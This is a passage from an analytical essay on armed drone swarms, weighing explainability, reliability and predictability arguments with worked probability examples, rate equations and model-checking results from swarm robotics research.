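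Engineers can also give a swarm things that birds lack, such as a boundary, a time limit or a person with a veto. Hälterlein notes that John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, whose RAND study did much to interest the US military in swarming, did not want a pure copy of nature either. They held that someone must keep "topsight", their word for a superior view of the whole situation. Hälterlein would answer that a commander who controls the swarm too closely loses the adaptability that made it attractive. This is true of a veto over every move, but much less so of a boundary, because the drones can still adapt freely inside it.

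### Whether explainability is worth requiring

Premise 5, that armed forces should use only explainable weapons, also has opponents. Ash Carter, a former US Secretary of Defense, wrote in a June 2022 essay that AI methods combine enormous numbers of tiny calculations to reach conclusions that people could not reach quickly, or perhaps at all. Trusilo quotes his conclusion that this makes "literal transparency", normally the starting point for ethical accountability, completely impractical. If Carter is right, a strict version of premise 5 would rule out much military AI, including software that sorts satellite photographs, so it can't be an objection to swarms in particular.

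Critics can reply that something else must then replace literal transparency. *White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to defence, says that defence-critical decisions must support human review. Carter's description also fits swarms rather poorly. The search drones follow three simple rules, but the exchanges between them are hard to follow. If each drone in a swarm ran a large neural network, both the individual drones and their exchanges would be hard to understand.

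Wood goes further than Carter and argues that explainability matters little to the people who use weapons, even where engineers can provide it. Many autonomous weapons in service contain no AI. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar emissions, and the close-in guns that protect ships react mainly to the speed and heading of approaching objects. Their crews need to know when the weapons will and won't work, and they can learn that without being able to redesign them. Some newer systems are opaque, such as the AI pilots that beat humans in a number of areas in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But Wood sees little danger of mistaken targets when fighter jets fight each other.

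Wood considers explanations worthless during an unsupervised attack, because nobody is there to read them, and he thinks they can do harm when someone is supervising the weapon. He borrows an example from Rudin, in which heatmaps mark the parts of a dog photograph that an image classifier used as evidence for a label. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. An officer with seconds to decide could easily mistake such a display for a justification. Armies might also treat explainability as a formality and stop training people on the particular system they will use.

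Wood would prefer a person who knows the machine as a handler knows a dog. He can distinguish at least six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, and knows which one means Buddy has found food. An animal psychologist might understand dogs in general better than Wood does but be worse at predicting what Buddy will do. Wood also cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. He blames poor teamwork between the crew, their combat system and other units rather than a lack of insight into how the system worked.

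This is a good argument against cluttering an operator's screen. It helps the defender of swarms less than it seems to, because Wood gives up explainability only where the handler can reliably predict the machine. He has in mind a dedicated handler for each system, or possibly for a small group of linked systems. The operator of a hundred expendable drones can't get to know any one drone, which flies a single attack, but can learn the swarm's habits if the software and the number of drones stay much the same between exercises.

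Familiarity also can't be passed on. Wood admits that even a detailed description of Buddy's sniffing would be little use to a stranger, and investigators and judges are strangers to the swarm. He accepts that explanations help engineers find out why a system failed, which is close to what remained of the critics' case after the bus. The critics need explanations in the log, and Wood mostly objects to explanations during a battle.

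According to Wood, Blanchard and Taddeo (2022) argue that machine learning makes AI-enabled weapons inherently unpredictable, and they object in particular to weapons that keep learning after deployment. Wood answers that they use a demanding definition of an autonomous weapon, and that a machine can occasionally surprise people without being unpredictable in any troubling sense. He leaves learning in the field out of his argument, and he assumes that developers act in good faith and program their weapons to hold fire when in doubt. His answer is convincing for a single machine that its makers have tested in a wide range of situations. In a swarm, however, drones that have each passed every test and learned nothing since can still meet in combinations that nobody has tested.

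### The defenders' argument

1. A swarm achieves its objective more dependably than other weapons, even when the enemy destroys some of its drones.
2. A weapon that dependably achieves its objective has acceptable effects.
3. If the effects of the whole are acceptable, it does not matter that nobody can predict the parts.
4. So armed forces are right to choose swarms.

Experiments and combat will have to settle premise 1. It has long had supporters. In a 2014 report quoted by The Nation, Paul Scharre, an early enthusiast, predicted that cooperation among many machines would produce "a coherent, intelligent whole".

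Byrnes and Olson's *Forged at the Edge of Chaos* supports premise 3. It discusses "emergent function weapons", a class that includes swarms, whose battlefield function appears only when many units act together. On that view, it makes little sense to judge one unit alone, because it can't do what the weapon is for. But a unit that can't carry out the mission alone can still kill someone if it has a warhead.

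The weakest step is inferring that a swarm that achieves its objective will also have acceptable effects. The two can differ greatly, as an invented example shows. A hundred armed drones attack a large depot. Each has a 90% chance of hitting its assigned target, a 9% chance of crashing or missing harmlessly, and a 1% chance of striking a protected object, such as a clinic or a bus. What happens to one drone doesn't affect the others. The mission succeeds if at least 80 drones hit their targets.

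Suppose a swarm of 100 drones attacks, and each drone independently has a 90% chance of hitting its target and a 1% chance of a wrongful strike. On average 90 drones will hit their targets. If the mission needs at least 80 hits, its chance of success is about 99.9%, which is extremely reliable by the usual standards. But the swarm also makes an average of one wrongful strike per attack, and the chance of at least one is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). In a thousand such attacks, the mission would fail about once, and around 630 attacks would hit something protected.

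The two results differ so much because drones that hit the depot can make up for drones that fail, but they can't make up for a strike on the clinic. If the swarm grows to 200 drones and still needs 80 hits, the mission is practically certain to succeed, but the chance of at least one wrongful strike rises to 87%.

Defenders can fairly reply that the calculation assumes the drones do not affect each other, so it applies equally to a hundred separate missiles. If those missiles went wrong 2% of the time, the swarm would be the less harmful choice. Defenders can add that the law of armed conflict does not require zero risk. Both points are correct, but they rest on comparing harms, so a defender who makes them is no longer arguing from the reliability of the mission.

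Coordination can reduce the harm or make it worse. Suppose that a drone may strike only if a second drone has also identified the target, and that each is wrong 1% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in one case out of 10,000, and the chance of any wrongful strike in an attack by a hundred drones falls to about 1%. But drones in a swarm usually run the same software, and whatever makes a bus look like an armoured vehicle to one may well do so to the other. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or disturbance disables or misleads many machines at once. In the worst case, a single fault has a 1% chance of occurring and misleads all hundred drones. The average is still one wrongful strike per attack, but all hundred strikes happen in the same attack.

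| Assumption | Average wrongful strikes per attack | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 drones, each with an unrelated 1% risk | 1 | 63% |
| 200 drones, each with an unrelated 1% risk | 2 | 87% |
| 100 drones, each with an unrelated 0.01% risk | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 drones, one shared fault with a 1% risk | 1 | 1%, but then 100 strikes |

Very low risks are also hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a drone goes wrong less than once in 10,000 strikes, a tester would need about 30,000 trial strikes without an error. Even then, *White paper* warns, operating conditions can differ from those in field tests, which can undermine a safety case based on testing alone.

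Robustness can also make an armed swarm more dangerous. *White paper* notes that in defence a degraded system should often carry on rather than halt, because doing nothing can itself mean failing the mission. This principle is sound for a search, but an armed swarm that has lost its radio link and half its cameras may still reach the depot and will be worse at recognising a clinic. A rule that makes the drones break off once they can no longer check each other's targets might be worth the loss in mission reliability.

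The defenders can repair their argument by treating "destroy the depot" and "spare everything else" as two tasks. Armed forces may then choose a swarm if it dependably achieves its objective and if both the average harm and the worst plausible case are acceptable in the stated conditions. This justifies no general claim about swarms, which fits the view in *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* that reliability assessments should guide particular uses of a weapon and not support blanket conclusions about it. The argument also needs figures on both tasks for a given weapon, and EDGE supplied neither set when it announced the Hunter 2-S.

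### The comparison with artillery

A defender might point out that armies have used weapons with unpredictable parts for centuries. Gunners can't predict exactly where an artillery shell will land, and nobody expects them to explain each crater, but they can predict the pattern that many shells will form. They measure its spread by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the centre of the pattern within which half of the shells fall. Real patterns are usually longer than they are wide, but if we assume a round one in which the shells scatter in a bell curve, the share that lands within a distance r of the centre is 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²). With a CEP of 50 metres, 50% fall within 50 metres of the centre, 94% within 100 metres and 99.8% within 150. A commander can use these figures to decide how close to a village the guns may fire.

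If artillery is acceptable, unpredictable parts can't by themselves make a weapon unacceptable. But the comparison supports the use of swarms only if their errors follow a pattern as well known and as limited as artillery's, and there are reasons to doubt that they do.

Fewer shells land farther from the aim point, so in this example a school 500 metres away is very unlikely to be hit. But a drone steers towards whatever looks like a target, so one that misclassifies a school bus as a troop carrier will fly the 500 metres to reach it. The risk then depends less on distance than on what else is in the area, and the commander may not know what is there.

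Shells also don't influence each other, so measurements of single shots apply to a whole volley. Drones, however, pass false positions and mistaken identifications to each other. Artillery does have common-cause failures, for instance when wrong wind data makes every shell land to one side. But an observer can watch the first rounds fall and correct the rest, whereas a swarm that attacks all at once leaves no time for this. An enemy can do little to change the scatter of shells in flight but a lot to mislead drones, with jamming, false navigation signals and decoys.

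Unlike a shell, a drone can turn back when a bus drives into the target area, if its software recognises the bus or its operator can still reach it. Swarms might therefore harm fewer civilians than artillery. To claim this, their makers would need something like the gunners' tables, which are based on a great many test firings. The swarm's tables would have to cover different terrain, different numbers of drones and enemy interference.

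### Unpredictable to whom

Trusilo counts the drones' unpredictability as a strength, but Stuff, a South African technology site, commented that it is desirable in a weapon you control and far less so in one you don't.

Engineers can to some extent make a swarm unpredictable to the enemy without making it unpredictable to the operator. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, called a seed. If the operator's side keeps the seeds secret, it can reproduce every random number, in a simulation before the flight or in an investigation afterwards, while the enemy sees drones turn without any visible pattern. Military radios that jump between frequencies rely on a shared secret in much the same way. Secret seeds don't help with gusts, lost messages and lost drones, which surprise both sides.

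The information the operator needs is also largely different from the information the enemy must not have. The operator has to foresee which objects the swarm will attack, in what area and with how many warheads. An enemy gunner wants to know when the next drone will come and from which direction. A swarm's targets, area of attack and number of warheads can be predictable even when the timing and direction of each drone's approach are not. The separation isn't perfect, because an enemy can often guess that the swarm will attack its radar, and will put guns around it.

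Openness can also help the enemy. If enemy engineers recover a crashed drone with readable rules and logs, they can work out how the swarm divides up its targets and where decoys would draw off the most drones. This is a reason to encrypt the logs and restrict who may inspect the software. It is a poor reason to keep no logs, because they can be kept secret from the enemy and still be available to the weapon's own operators and investigators.

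The enemy can also make the swarm less predictable to its operator. Jamming changes which messages arrive, and false navigation signals make the drones miscalculate their positions. An operator's forecast is reliable only if the enemy behaves roughly as the mock enemy did in the trials.

Wood's dog, Buddy, is predictable to his owner but not to a passer-by. How easy emergent group behaviour is to predict also depends partly on who is watching. An engineer who has run a thousand simulated searches expects the drones to spread out, while a recruit reading the three rules for the first time probably doesn't. The word "emergent" on a data sheet therefore doesn't show whether the operator can predict what the swarm will do.

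### Choosing the level

Trusilo concludes that predictability, transparency and reliability are matters of degree. He says evaluators have to decide at what level to judge a system, how much of each quality to require, and how much risk to tolerate, even for unarmed systems. This is sensible, but he gives no rule for choosing the level, so his conclusion doesn't help a minister decide whether to approve a purchase. At least three rules are possible, and the case of drone 12, which hit a bus while the swarm destroyed a convoy, shows how they differ.

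A weapon should be judged where it applies force. For drones that explode on impact, this means judging the single drone once it commits to a target. Its route beforehand may be as unpredictable as the designer likes. Drone 12 fails this test even though the mission succeeded. A swarm that only takes photographs never applies force, so only its overall result matters. Engineers can design for this rule. The trade magazine Uncrewed Systems describes control software that has fixed states and triggers for high-risk events. Within a state, the software lets behaviour vary randomly for tasks such as searching, where bounded unpredictability is useful. The rule's weakness is that harm can add up. Twenty strikes on vehicles crossing a bridge may each be acceptable but together bring down a bridge that a town depends on.

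**One option is to judge the swarm at the level where the commander decides.** The commander chooses an area, a time and a kind of target for the whole group. Hälterlein reports that commanders of the Perdix, a swarm of micro-drones of which the Pentagon flew 103 in a 2016 test, address the swarm rather than individual drones. Under this rule, they would have to foresee anything that could change the decision to launch, such as the chance that some drone hits a bus, but not which drone would hit it. This deals well with harm that adds up across the swarm. But armed forces can lower the standard by delegating more, since a commander who decides less has less to foresee. Hälterlein describes a trend towards commanders who state their intent and leave the swarm to carry it out. The rule therefore depends on the quality of the human decision. Trusilo has since stressed that meaningful human control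 remains essential, in an interview summarised in St.Gallen Collegium's *Daniel Trusilo interviewed by ZEIT Online on the ethics of AI* (2026).

One option is to let the complaint determine whether the group or the individual drone must be explainable. If a convoy escapes, the commander has to explain the behaviour of the group, but if a bus burns, someone has to explain what a single drone did. This rule fits the way investigations work, and it gives the best reason for keeping a separate log for every drone. But it applies only after a complaint, so it can't help anyone decide whether to launch, and it fails if the log was destroyed with the drone.

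An armed swarm's explainability is best judged at the point where the weapon applies force, because people get hurt there and because nobody can move that point by redrawing the chain of command. Explanation is also needed at the commander's level, to catch harm that adds up across many strikes. Under this standard, defenders of the Hunter 2-S could ignore the drones' flight paths and how the swarm assigns attacks. Critics could still insist on evidence, for each dive, of what the drone identified its target as, how often such identifications are wrong, and whether the other drones would make the same mistake.

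## When randomness in single robots averages out

The case for swarms depends on a commander being able to predict what the group will achieve without predicting what each drone will do. Insurers do something similar when they forecast how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Mathematicians have methods for making such forecasts for robots, and these also show when the forecasts will fail.

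Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, treat every robot's behavior as random from the start. Chance events make a robot's path practically impossible to calculate, as they did for drone 7 in the opening example, but the group can still have a simple probabilistic description.

### A forecast from two probabilities

Suppose that 100 scouting drones are looking for vehicles. Each drone searches until it finds one, flies back to deliver a picture of it, and then starts searching again. In any given minute, a searching drone has a 5% chance of finding a vehicle, and a returning drone has a 20% chance of finishing its delivery. These figures are invented, but engineers could measure real ones in trials.

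Nobody knows when any particular drone will find a vehicle. But if 80 drones are searching, about four will find one in the next minute and leave the search. If the other 20 are returning, about four of those will finish and rejoin the search, so the number of drones in each group stays roughly the same.

To turn this into an equation, let s be the share of drones that are searching. The share returning is then 1 − s, and with t in minutes,

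ds/dt = −0.05s + 0.2(1 − s)

In this rate equation, 0.05s is the flow of drones out of the search and 0.2(1 − s) is the flow back into it. The share of drones searching, s, stops changing when the two flows are equal, at s = 0.2/(0.05 + 0.2) = 0.8. If all the drones start out searching, the solution is s = 0.8 + 0.2e^(−0.25t), so 87% are searching after four minutes and 81% after twelve.

Once the swarm has settled, and provided the drones act independently, the number searching will be between 72 and 88 about 97% of the time. A commander could plan with that forecast, even though a prediction that a particular drone is searching would be wrong one time in five.

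Rate equations can account for real robots getting in each other's way. Lerman and colleagues draw a diagram of the states a single robot can be in, then write one equation for each state, adding the robots that enter it and subtracting those that leave. In one of their examples, robots collect pucks from an arena and carry them home. When two robots meet, they turn away from each other, which takes each of them three seconds. A robot that meets no others gets home in 16 seconds. With N robots in the arena, the estimated time is 16 × (1 + 0.08 × 3 × N) seconds, where 0.08 is the rate at which a robot on its way home detects others. This gives 35 seconds for five robots and 54 for ten. In a crowded enough arena, the robots would spend all their time avoiding each other. The formula is rough, since it gives 20 seconds for a lone robot, which has no others to avoid.

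Such equations can work even for small groups. Lerman and colleagues cite a study of how ants divide up tasks, in which the averaged equations agreed with an exact random model for as few as ten ants. In another study, the equations agreed with simulations of 16 to 24 robots.

### What the equations assume

The basic method requires that a robot's next state depend only on its present one. The search drones in the opening example break this rule because each consults a map of past searches. A modeller can include the map in the drone's state, but even a map that only marked each of the 400 cells as searched or unsearched could take about 10^120 forms. Rate equations therefore work better for robots that only react than for robots that remember and plan. For robots that remember and plan, modellers have to choose coarser states, such as "most nearby cells searched", and test whether the model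 still matches the robots' behaviour.

The simplest equations also assume that the robots and the things they look for are evenly spread. *Modeling and Mathematical Analysis of Swarms of Microscopic Robots* notes that, by the law of large numbers, different runs of a large swarm should turn out nearly identical. But it says the standard approach is too coarse when interactions depend on where the robots are, so it proposes rates that vary from place to place.

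A third simplification, the mean-field approximation, calculates the effect of the average number of robots in a state and ignores how that number varies. Suppose near-collisions in a valley are proportional to the square of the number of drones in it. If five drones are always there, the square is always 25. If the valley is empty half the time and holds ten drones the other half, the average is still five drones, but the average square is 50, so there are twice as many near-collisions as the approximation predicts. The approximation is good when the number of robots stays close to its average.

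### How the scatter shrinks

Lerman and colleagues stress that an averaged model describes many runs taken together and does not reproduce any single run. A commander has only one run, so they need to know how far it might differ from the average.

Suppose each of N drones succeeds with probability 0.7, independently of the others. On average 70% succeed, whatever the size of the swarm. The share that succeeds varies around that average with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/N), which is 0.145 for 10 drones and 0.046 for 100. Roughly two-thirds of results lie within one standard deviation of the average, and 95% within two. A swarm of 10 will therefore often end up between 55% and 85%, while a swarm of 100 will usually land between 65% and 75%.

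A swarm's average behaviour is far less certain than a gas's. For the molecules in a litre of air, the same formula gives a scatter of a few parts in a trillion. But for many purposes, a forecast that is usually right to within five percentage points is good enough to plan with. Beni's definition of a swarm is too strict for those purposes. Beni, who helped to introduce the word "swarm" into robotics, had in mind groups of more than 100 robots, but described a swarm as "not as large as to be dealt with statistical averages" (quoted by Cheraghi and colleagues).

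### When the drones share a problem

The calculation changes if the drones' successes and failures are linked. The correlation r measures the link, from 0 when the outcomes are unrelated to 1 when all the drones succeed or fail together. If p is each drone's chance of success, the variance of the successful share (the square of its standard deviation) is

p(1 − p)[1/N + r(1 − 1/N)]

The 1/N term comes from individual drones and shrinks as the swarm grows. The term with r comes from pairs of drones, and it does not shrink because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of drones. A swarm of 100 has 4,950 pairs. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.1, the standard deviation for 100 drones is 0.151, about the same as for nine independent ones. Even for a million drones, it would be as large as for ten independent ones.

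| Number of drones | Unrelated outcomes | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.151 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 can arise from a serious shared problem. If an enemy jams the drones' radios on half of all days, each drone might succeed with probability 0.845 on clear days and 0.555 on jammed days, which gives a correlation of 0.1. The average is still 0.7, so a maker could truthfully advertise the same 70% success rate for this swarm as for one whose drones succeed or fail independently. But if the mission needs 60 successes out of 100, the independent swarm fails about 1% of the time, while the swarm that faces the jammer fails about 40% of the time, almost always on jammed days.

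Defenders can reply that the commander should send more drones. If 60 successes are still enough, a swarm of 200 will almost never fail, because even on a jammed day about 111 drones succeed. Spare drones help against problems that weaken the whole swarm, but not against a common-cause failure that stops every drone at once.

Lerman and colleagues considered large swings unlikely when agents are fairly independent and each responds to a few local facts. They were writing about puck-collecting robots that nobody was trying to mislead. A jammer or a false navigation signal creates correlations among the robots that the researchers did not expect.

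### When the defenders' claim follows

The defenders are right that, under certain conditions, a swarm can be predictable even when its individual robots are not. The swarm needs many robots, because the scatter shrinks only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. Their failures must be largely unrelated. Small differences must die out rather than grow until they dominate the group's behavior. And someone must know how the robots behave in the environment where they will be used.

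A swarm that photographs farmland on a calm day can meet all four conditions. In an attack on a defended convoy, the commander controls only the number of drones. Even when the conditions hold and the share of successes is predictable, the number of wrongful strikes still grows with the size of the swarm, as the depot example showed.

### Two stable outcomes

Feedback can defeat averaging even when every drone works perfectly. Suppose that 100 drones have to agree on which of two valleys to search, A or B. In each round, every drone asks three others, picked at random, which valley they favour, and adopts the majority view. One time in ten it ignores the answers and picks a valley at random. If x is the share that favours A, the expected share one round later is

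0.9(3x² − 2x³) + 0.05

An even split stays even, but any lead tends to grow. By this formula, a lead of 52 to 48 becomes 82 to 18 after ten rounds and settles at about 94 to 6. The same happens for B if B is ahead. A system with two such resting points is called bistable.

If the drones start evenly split, valley A wins half of all missions and valley B wins the other half. Average support for A is 50%, but a settled swarm practically never shows that figure. Adding drones doesn't make the winner easier to predict. In a swarm of 10,000, support varies less around each outcome, but the choice between the two is still a coin toss. A larger swarm is more predictable if one valley starts out ahead. In a swarm of 100, chance shifts the share by about five percentage points in a round, which can overturn a lead of 52 to 48. In a swarm of 10,000, it shifts the share by only half a point.

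Engineers often want this kind of feedback because it makes the group commit to one choice. If either valley will do, the commander can predict everything that matters. But if valley B has a village, the commander has to know which valley the drones will choose, and an enemy may be able to determine that choice by sending false votes to a few drones early on.

The two outcomes exist only while the drones mostly respond to each other. If they pick at random more than a third of the time, both outcomes disappear and the swarm stays roughly evenly split. If a drone that receives no answer also picks at random, a jammer that blocks enough answers will keep a swarm that always reached agreement from ever doing so, although no drone has broken down and no rule has changed.

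### Sudden changes of pattern

Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2023), in *Indirect Swarm Control*, studied pattern changes in nearly the simplest robots that show them. Each robot drives at a constant speed and has a single sensor, which detects only whether another robot is inside a cone in front of it. The robot turns one way if it detects another robot and the other way if it doesn't. Simulated groups following this rule produced six patterns: a steady rotating circle, a pulsing circle, a lopsided ring, a circle that kept collapsing and re-forming, a disorganised crowd, and a group that broke into pieces.

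Which pattern appeared depended on the number of robots, their speed and turning rate, the range and width of the sensor's cone, and the starting positions. Vega and colleagues plotted the results in phase diagrams, which show which pattern appears under which conditions. On their diagram of cone width against number of robots, the steady circle occupies only a thin band. They also proved that a perfect circle can sustain itself if the cone's width is 360 degrees divided by the number of robots and the robots can turn tightly enough. That width is 30 degrees for twelve robots and 36 degrees for ten, so losing two robots could push a group out of the band.

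An operator with such a chart can predict the pattern and see how close the swarm is to an edge. Without the chart, a hundred good flights with twelve robots are weak evidence about how a flight with ten will go. Lerman and colleagues warn that near such edges a system can end up far from its average behaviour.

The charts have limits too. Even this simple swarm has five settings, and a flat chart shows only two of them at a time. The researchers set some of the borders between patterns by how the groups looked. The pulsing and collapsing circles do not appear on the charts because they arise only from very specific starting positions.

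### Learned behaviour and an active enemy

The robots discussed so far follow rules that an engineer can read, but a neural network trained by trial and error has no diagram of states from which to derive the equations. Engineers can still measure how often trained drones switch between activities, and Lerman and colleagues suggest fitting the rates to data in this way when nobody can calculate them. But measured rates apply only to conditions like those in the trials, and a network may react quite differently to a sight missing from its training.

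An enemy can also change the rates on purpose. In the scouting example, 80% of the drones are searching at any moment because each finds a vehicle about once every 20 minutes. If the enemy scatters enough decoys that each drone finds a vehicle or a decoy every five minutes, the share falls to 50%, and the other half of the swarm is delivering pictures, mostly of decoys. The equation still holds, but the commander's prediction is wrong because it uses the old rate.

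Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that this threat grows as groups of drones rely more on learning and coordination. An adversary with its own AI could manipulate what the drones see, which messages arrive and what feedback they get on their results. Small manipulations could build up over many decisions until the team suddenly breaks down, without any obvious component failure. The four-page paper calls for research that goes beyond robustness to noise and faults and develops foundations for keeping group behaviour safe against an opponent who adapts. Because those foundations still need to be developed, the paper can't be cited as a guarantee for learned swarms.

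### Checking every course of events

Engineers who want more than an average can use model checking, in which a program checks every course of events that a model allows against a stated property. A simulation follows one course at a time and may miss one that violates the property. Probabilistic model checking also calculates how likely the property is to hold.

Konur, Dixon and Fisher (2012), in *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking*, used a program called PRISM to analyse how effective robot swarms are. An earlier paper by the same three, *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, explains the method for robots that gather food. Each robot searches, grabs food, carries it to the nest, goes home empty-handed or rests. Searching uses up the swarm's energy and food restores it. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.59 that the swarm's energy never falls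 below its starting level from time step 2,000 to time step 10,000.

The 0.59 figure covers swarms of 100 to 500 robots and every chance of finding food from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. In the simulations, the swarm gained energy when the chance was above 0.5 and lost energy when it was below. The figure therefore mostly reflects the share of assumed food supplies that were rich enough, not how often a given swarm in a given field succeeds. In a variant where robots left the nest more readily when others were finding food, PRISM gave a probability of 0.99 that the number of searching robots would stay at ten or more after step 2,000. That figure also covers a range of swarm sizes and settings.

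The main obstacle is the number of states. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues placed robots on a five-by-five grid. Each robot can be in any of 25 squares, face any of four directions and be in one of two modes, which makes 200 states. Two robots have 200 × 200 = 40,000 joint states, and three have 8 million. Most of their checks with two robots took under two minutes, while some with three took several hours. Faster computers help only a little, because each additional robot multiplies the number of states by 200. Konur and colleagues put PRISM's capacity at around 10 billion states, which five robots would exceed with 320 billion. The twenty drones in the opening example, with 400 cells and four headings each, would have about 10^64 joint states even without counting their maps.

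Konur and colleagues avoided this by counting how many robots were in each state and ignoring which ones they were. A hundred robots with five possible states each have about 8 × 10^69 joint states, but only about 4.6 million different sets of counts. Counting works because the robots are identical, but it discards their positions. At each step, the model moves the expected number of robots from one state to another, rounded to a whole number, and leaves out the scatter around that number. This matters for the defenders' claim because the check, though exhaustive, covers only the averaged swarm. It can't prove that the randomness averages out, since the model already assumes this.

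### A fault that three robots can reveal

Dixon and colleagues treated each robot separately and found a real fault in the alpha algorithm using only three robots. The algorithm is meant to hold a swarm together by radio. Each robot drives forward and repeatedly signals to check whether others are in range. If too few reply, it turns round. Once it is back in contact, it turns in a random direction so that the swarm does not bunch up.

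They tested the property that no robot stays out of contact forever, and the program found a sequence of events that violates it. Two robots drive north together while the third drives south, loses contact and turns round. It then follows the others north at the same speed, always just out of range. The other two are still in contact with each other, so neither turns back. Every robot has followed its rules, but the swarm has permanently lost a member. Engineers already knew of this weakness, and the algorithm's designer had dealt with it in a later version, but the program found it without guidance on where to look.

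Changing how the model treats time can also turn a pass into a fail, even when the robots stay the same. Even two robots could lose each other forever if they moved in turns, but this never happened if they moved simultaneously. The researchers had expected simultaneous movement to be less realistic, but decided it was the better assumption because the real robots check their contacts several times during each step and so react almost together. Dixon says in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms* that such checks are not intended to replace simulations or experiments with real robots.

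A property proved for a swarm of three robots may not hold for a swarm of thirty. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, developed a way to check one small abstract model and draw conclusions about a swarm of any size. Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, did the same for robots that act at random. They point out that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case, so their method gives an answer only in some cases. It checks a model that allows everything the real swarm could do and possibly more. A property that holds throughout the model therefore also holds for the swarm, but a violation in the model may not show whether the swarm itself would violate the property. They tried the method on foraging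 robots, robots on a track and a jammed communication channel.

Their method can also check properties of individual robots, whereas rate equations typically describe only the whole population. This is a considerable advantage for an armed swarm, because a commander may need to know whether any single drone can leave the permitted area.

### Almost certain above 27 robots

When a model is too large to check exhaustively, engineers can use statistical model checking, which means running the model many times at random and estimating how often the property holds. This method works for much larger groups, but it doesn't give definitive assurance.

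In *Early Validation of Cyber-Physical Space Systems via Multi-Concerns Integration*, Li, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2020) analysed a swarm modelled on honeybees, which gather at the warmest spot on the comb. The robots wander at random over a ten-by-ten grid. When two collide, they stop and measure the temperature, and the warmer it is, the longer they stay. They have no memory and do not communicate. A lone robot never collides with another, so it never measures the temperature and cannot find the warmest spot. Three robots formed a cluster there within 1,000 time units in fewer than 10% of cases. With more than 27 robots, success was almost certain.

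The result is nearly always predictable even though no robot's path is, which appears to support the defenders strongly, but part of the improvement comes from how the researchers defined success. For groups larger than 15, they required only 15 robots at the warmest spot, whatever the group's size. That is 75% of a swarm of 20 but 56% of a swarm of 27, so the test gets easier as the swarm grows. The figure of 27 is also specific to this grid, time limit and set of waiting times. The robots' chances generally rose when they waited for less time.

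Larger groups do better in this swarm because the robots collide more often, not because their individual randomness averages out. Each robot's success therefore depends on the others, which makes the simple scatter formula unsafe to use. If the robots were independent, adding more would make the share that succeeded vary less, but wouldn't raise its average. A defender who claims that the swarm has both cooperation and independent failures has to show this by experiment.

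In a second model, Li and colleagues simulated drones that searched a city for 500 disaster victims. More drones and more charging stations made success more likely, but each additional drone helped less than the one before because all the drones started from the same place. Starting them closer to the victims improved the odds. This method can handle much larger models than an exhaustive check can. One check with 20 drones, 500 buildings and 1,000 victims took about 33 minutes.

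### Saying what the swarm should do

All these methods test a property that somebody has written down. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) lists specifying such properties for a swarm among the open problems of swarm robotics. Engineers can specify a single robot conventionally, by its speed, range and rules. But a swarm's performance depends on emergent behaviour, which the field still needs ways to specify at the level of the swarm.

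Some swarm-level properties are easy to state precisely enough to test, such as the search swarm's target of 95% of the cells within half an hour. "The swarm stays together" is harder to state. Dixon and colleagues required any robot that lost contact with all the others to regain contact with at least one. A group of four could meet this requirement even if two pairs drove off in opposite directions, because every robot would still have a partner. The requirement was adequate only because they tested groups of two and three.

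Unwanted behaviour is harder still to specify, because the list of things a swarm should never do may be endless. A checking program will find a forbidden course of events only if someone thought to forbid it. The effects clause in the Geneva texts combines requirements that are easy to define exactly with others that are not. A program can test whether a model ever lets a drone dive outside a given square, because "outside the square" has an exact meaning. Testing whether the swarm will spare civilians requires someone to first define what a civilian looks like in the drone's camera data.

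## What laboratory robots show about robustness

Swarms are usually argued to be robust because they have members to spare. According to Cheraghi and colleagues, when a swarm loses some robots, the others should make up for them and the task should continue as efficiently as before. Winfield and Nembrini observed in *Safety in numbers* (2006) that researchers often asserted this robustness but less often backed it with evidence. In experiments so far, swarms have coped well with robots that stop working completely, but much worse with robots that still partly work.

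### Counting the spares

Engineers call a system k-out-of-N if it has N parts and works as long as at least k of them do. If each robot works with probability r, and the robots fail independently, the swarm succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, i) × r^i × (1 − r)^(N − i), summed from i = k to i = N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i robots out of N. As an illustration, take ten robots that each work with probability 0.9. If the task needs all ten, the swarm succeeds only 35% of the time. If seven are enough, the chances of having exactly ten, nine, eight or seven working robots add up to about 0.987. With 100 robots and a need for 70, the swarm will practically never fail for lack of robots.

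The formula assumes that robots fail independently, but drones jammed by the same device or running software with the same fault can fail together, which can invalidate the formula. It also assumes that a broken robot only reduces the number of working robots and has no other effect.

Suppose instead that each robot has a 2% chance of a fault that holds the whole group back. The probability that none of N robots has the fault is 0.98^N, which is 0.82 for ten robots and 0.13 for 100. As with wrongful strikes in the depot example, every extra robot adds to the risk. To give the swarm of 100 the same 0.82 probability, its makers would have to cut the risk per robot from 2% to 0.2%.

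### Which faults hold a swarm back

To find out which faults are of this second kind, Winfield and Nembrini used failure mode and effect analysis, in which engineers list every way a part can fail and work out how each failure affects the whole system. The robots in their swarm use radio to stay together, much as in the alpha algorithm, then move to a beacon and surround it. Marine robots might one day contain an oil spill this way.

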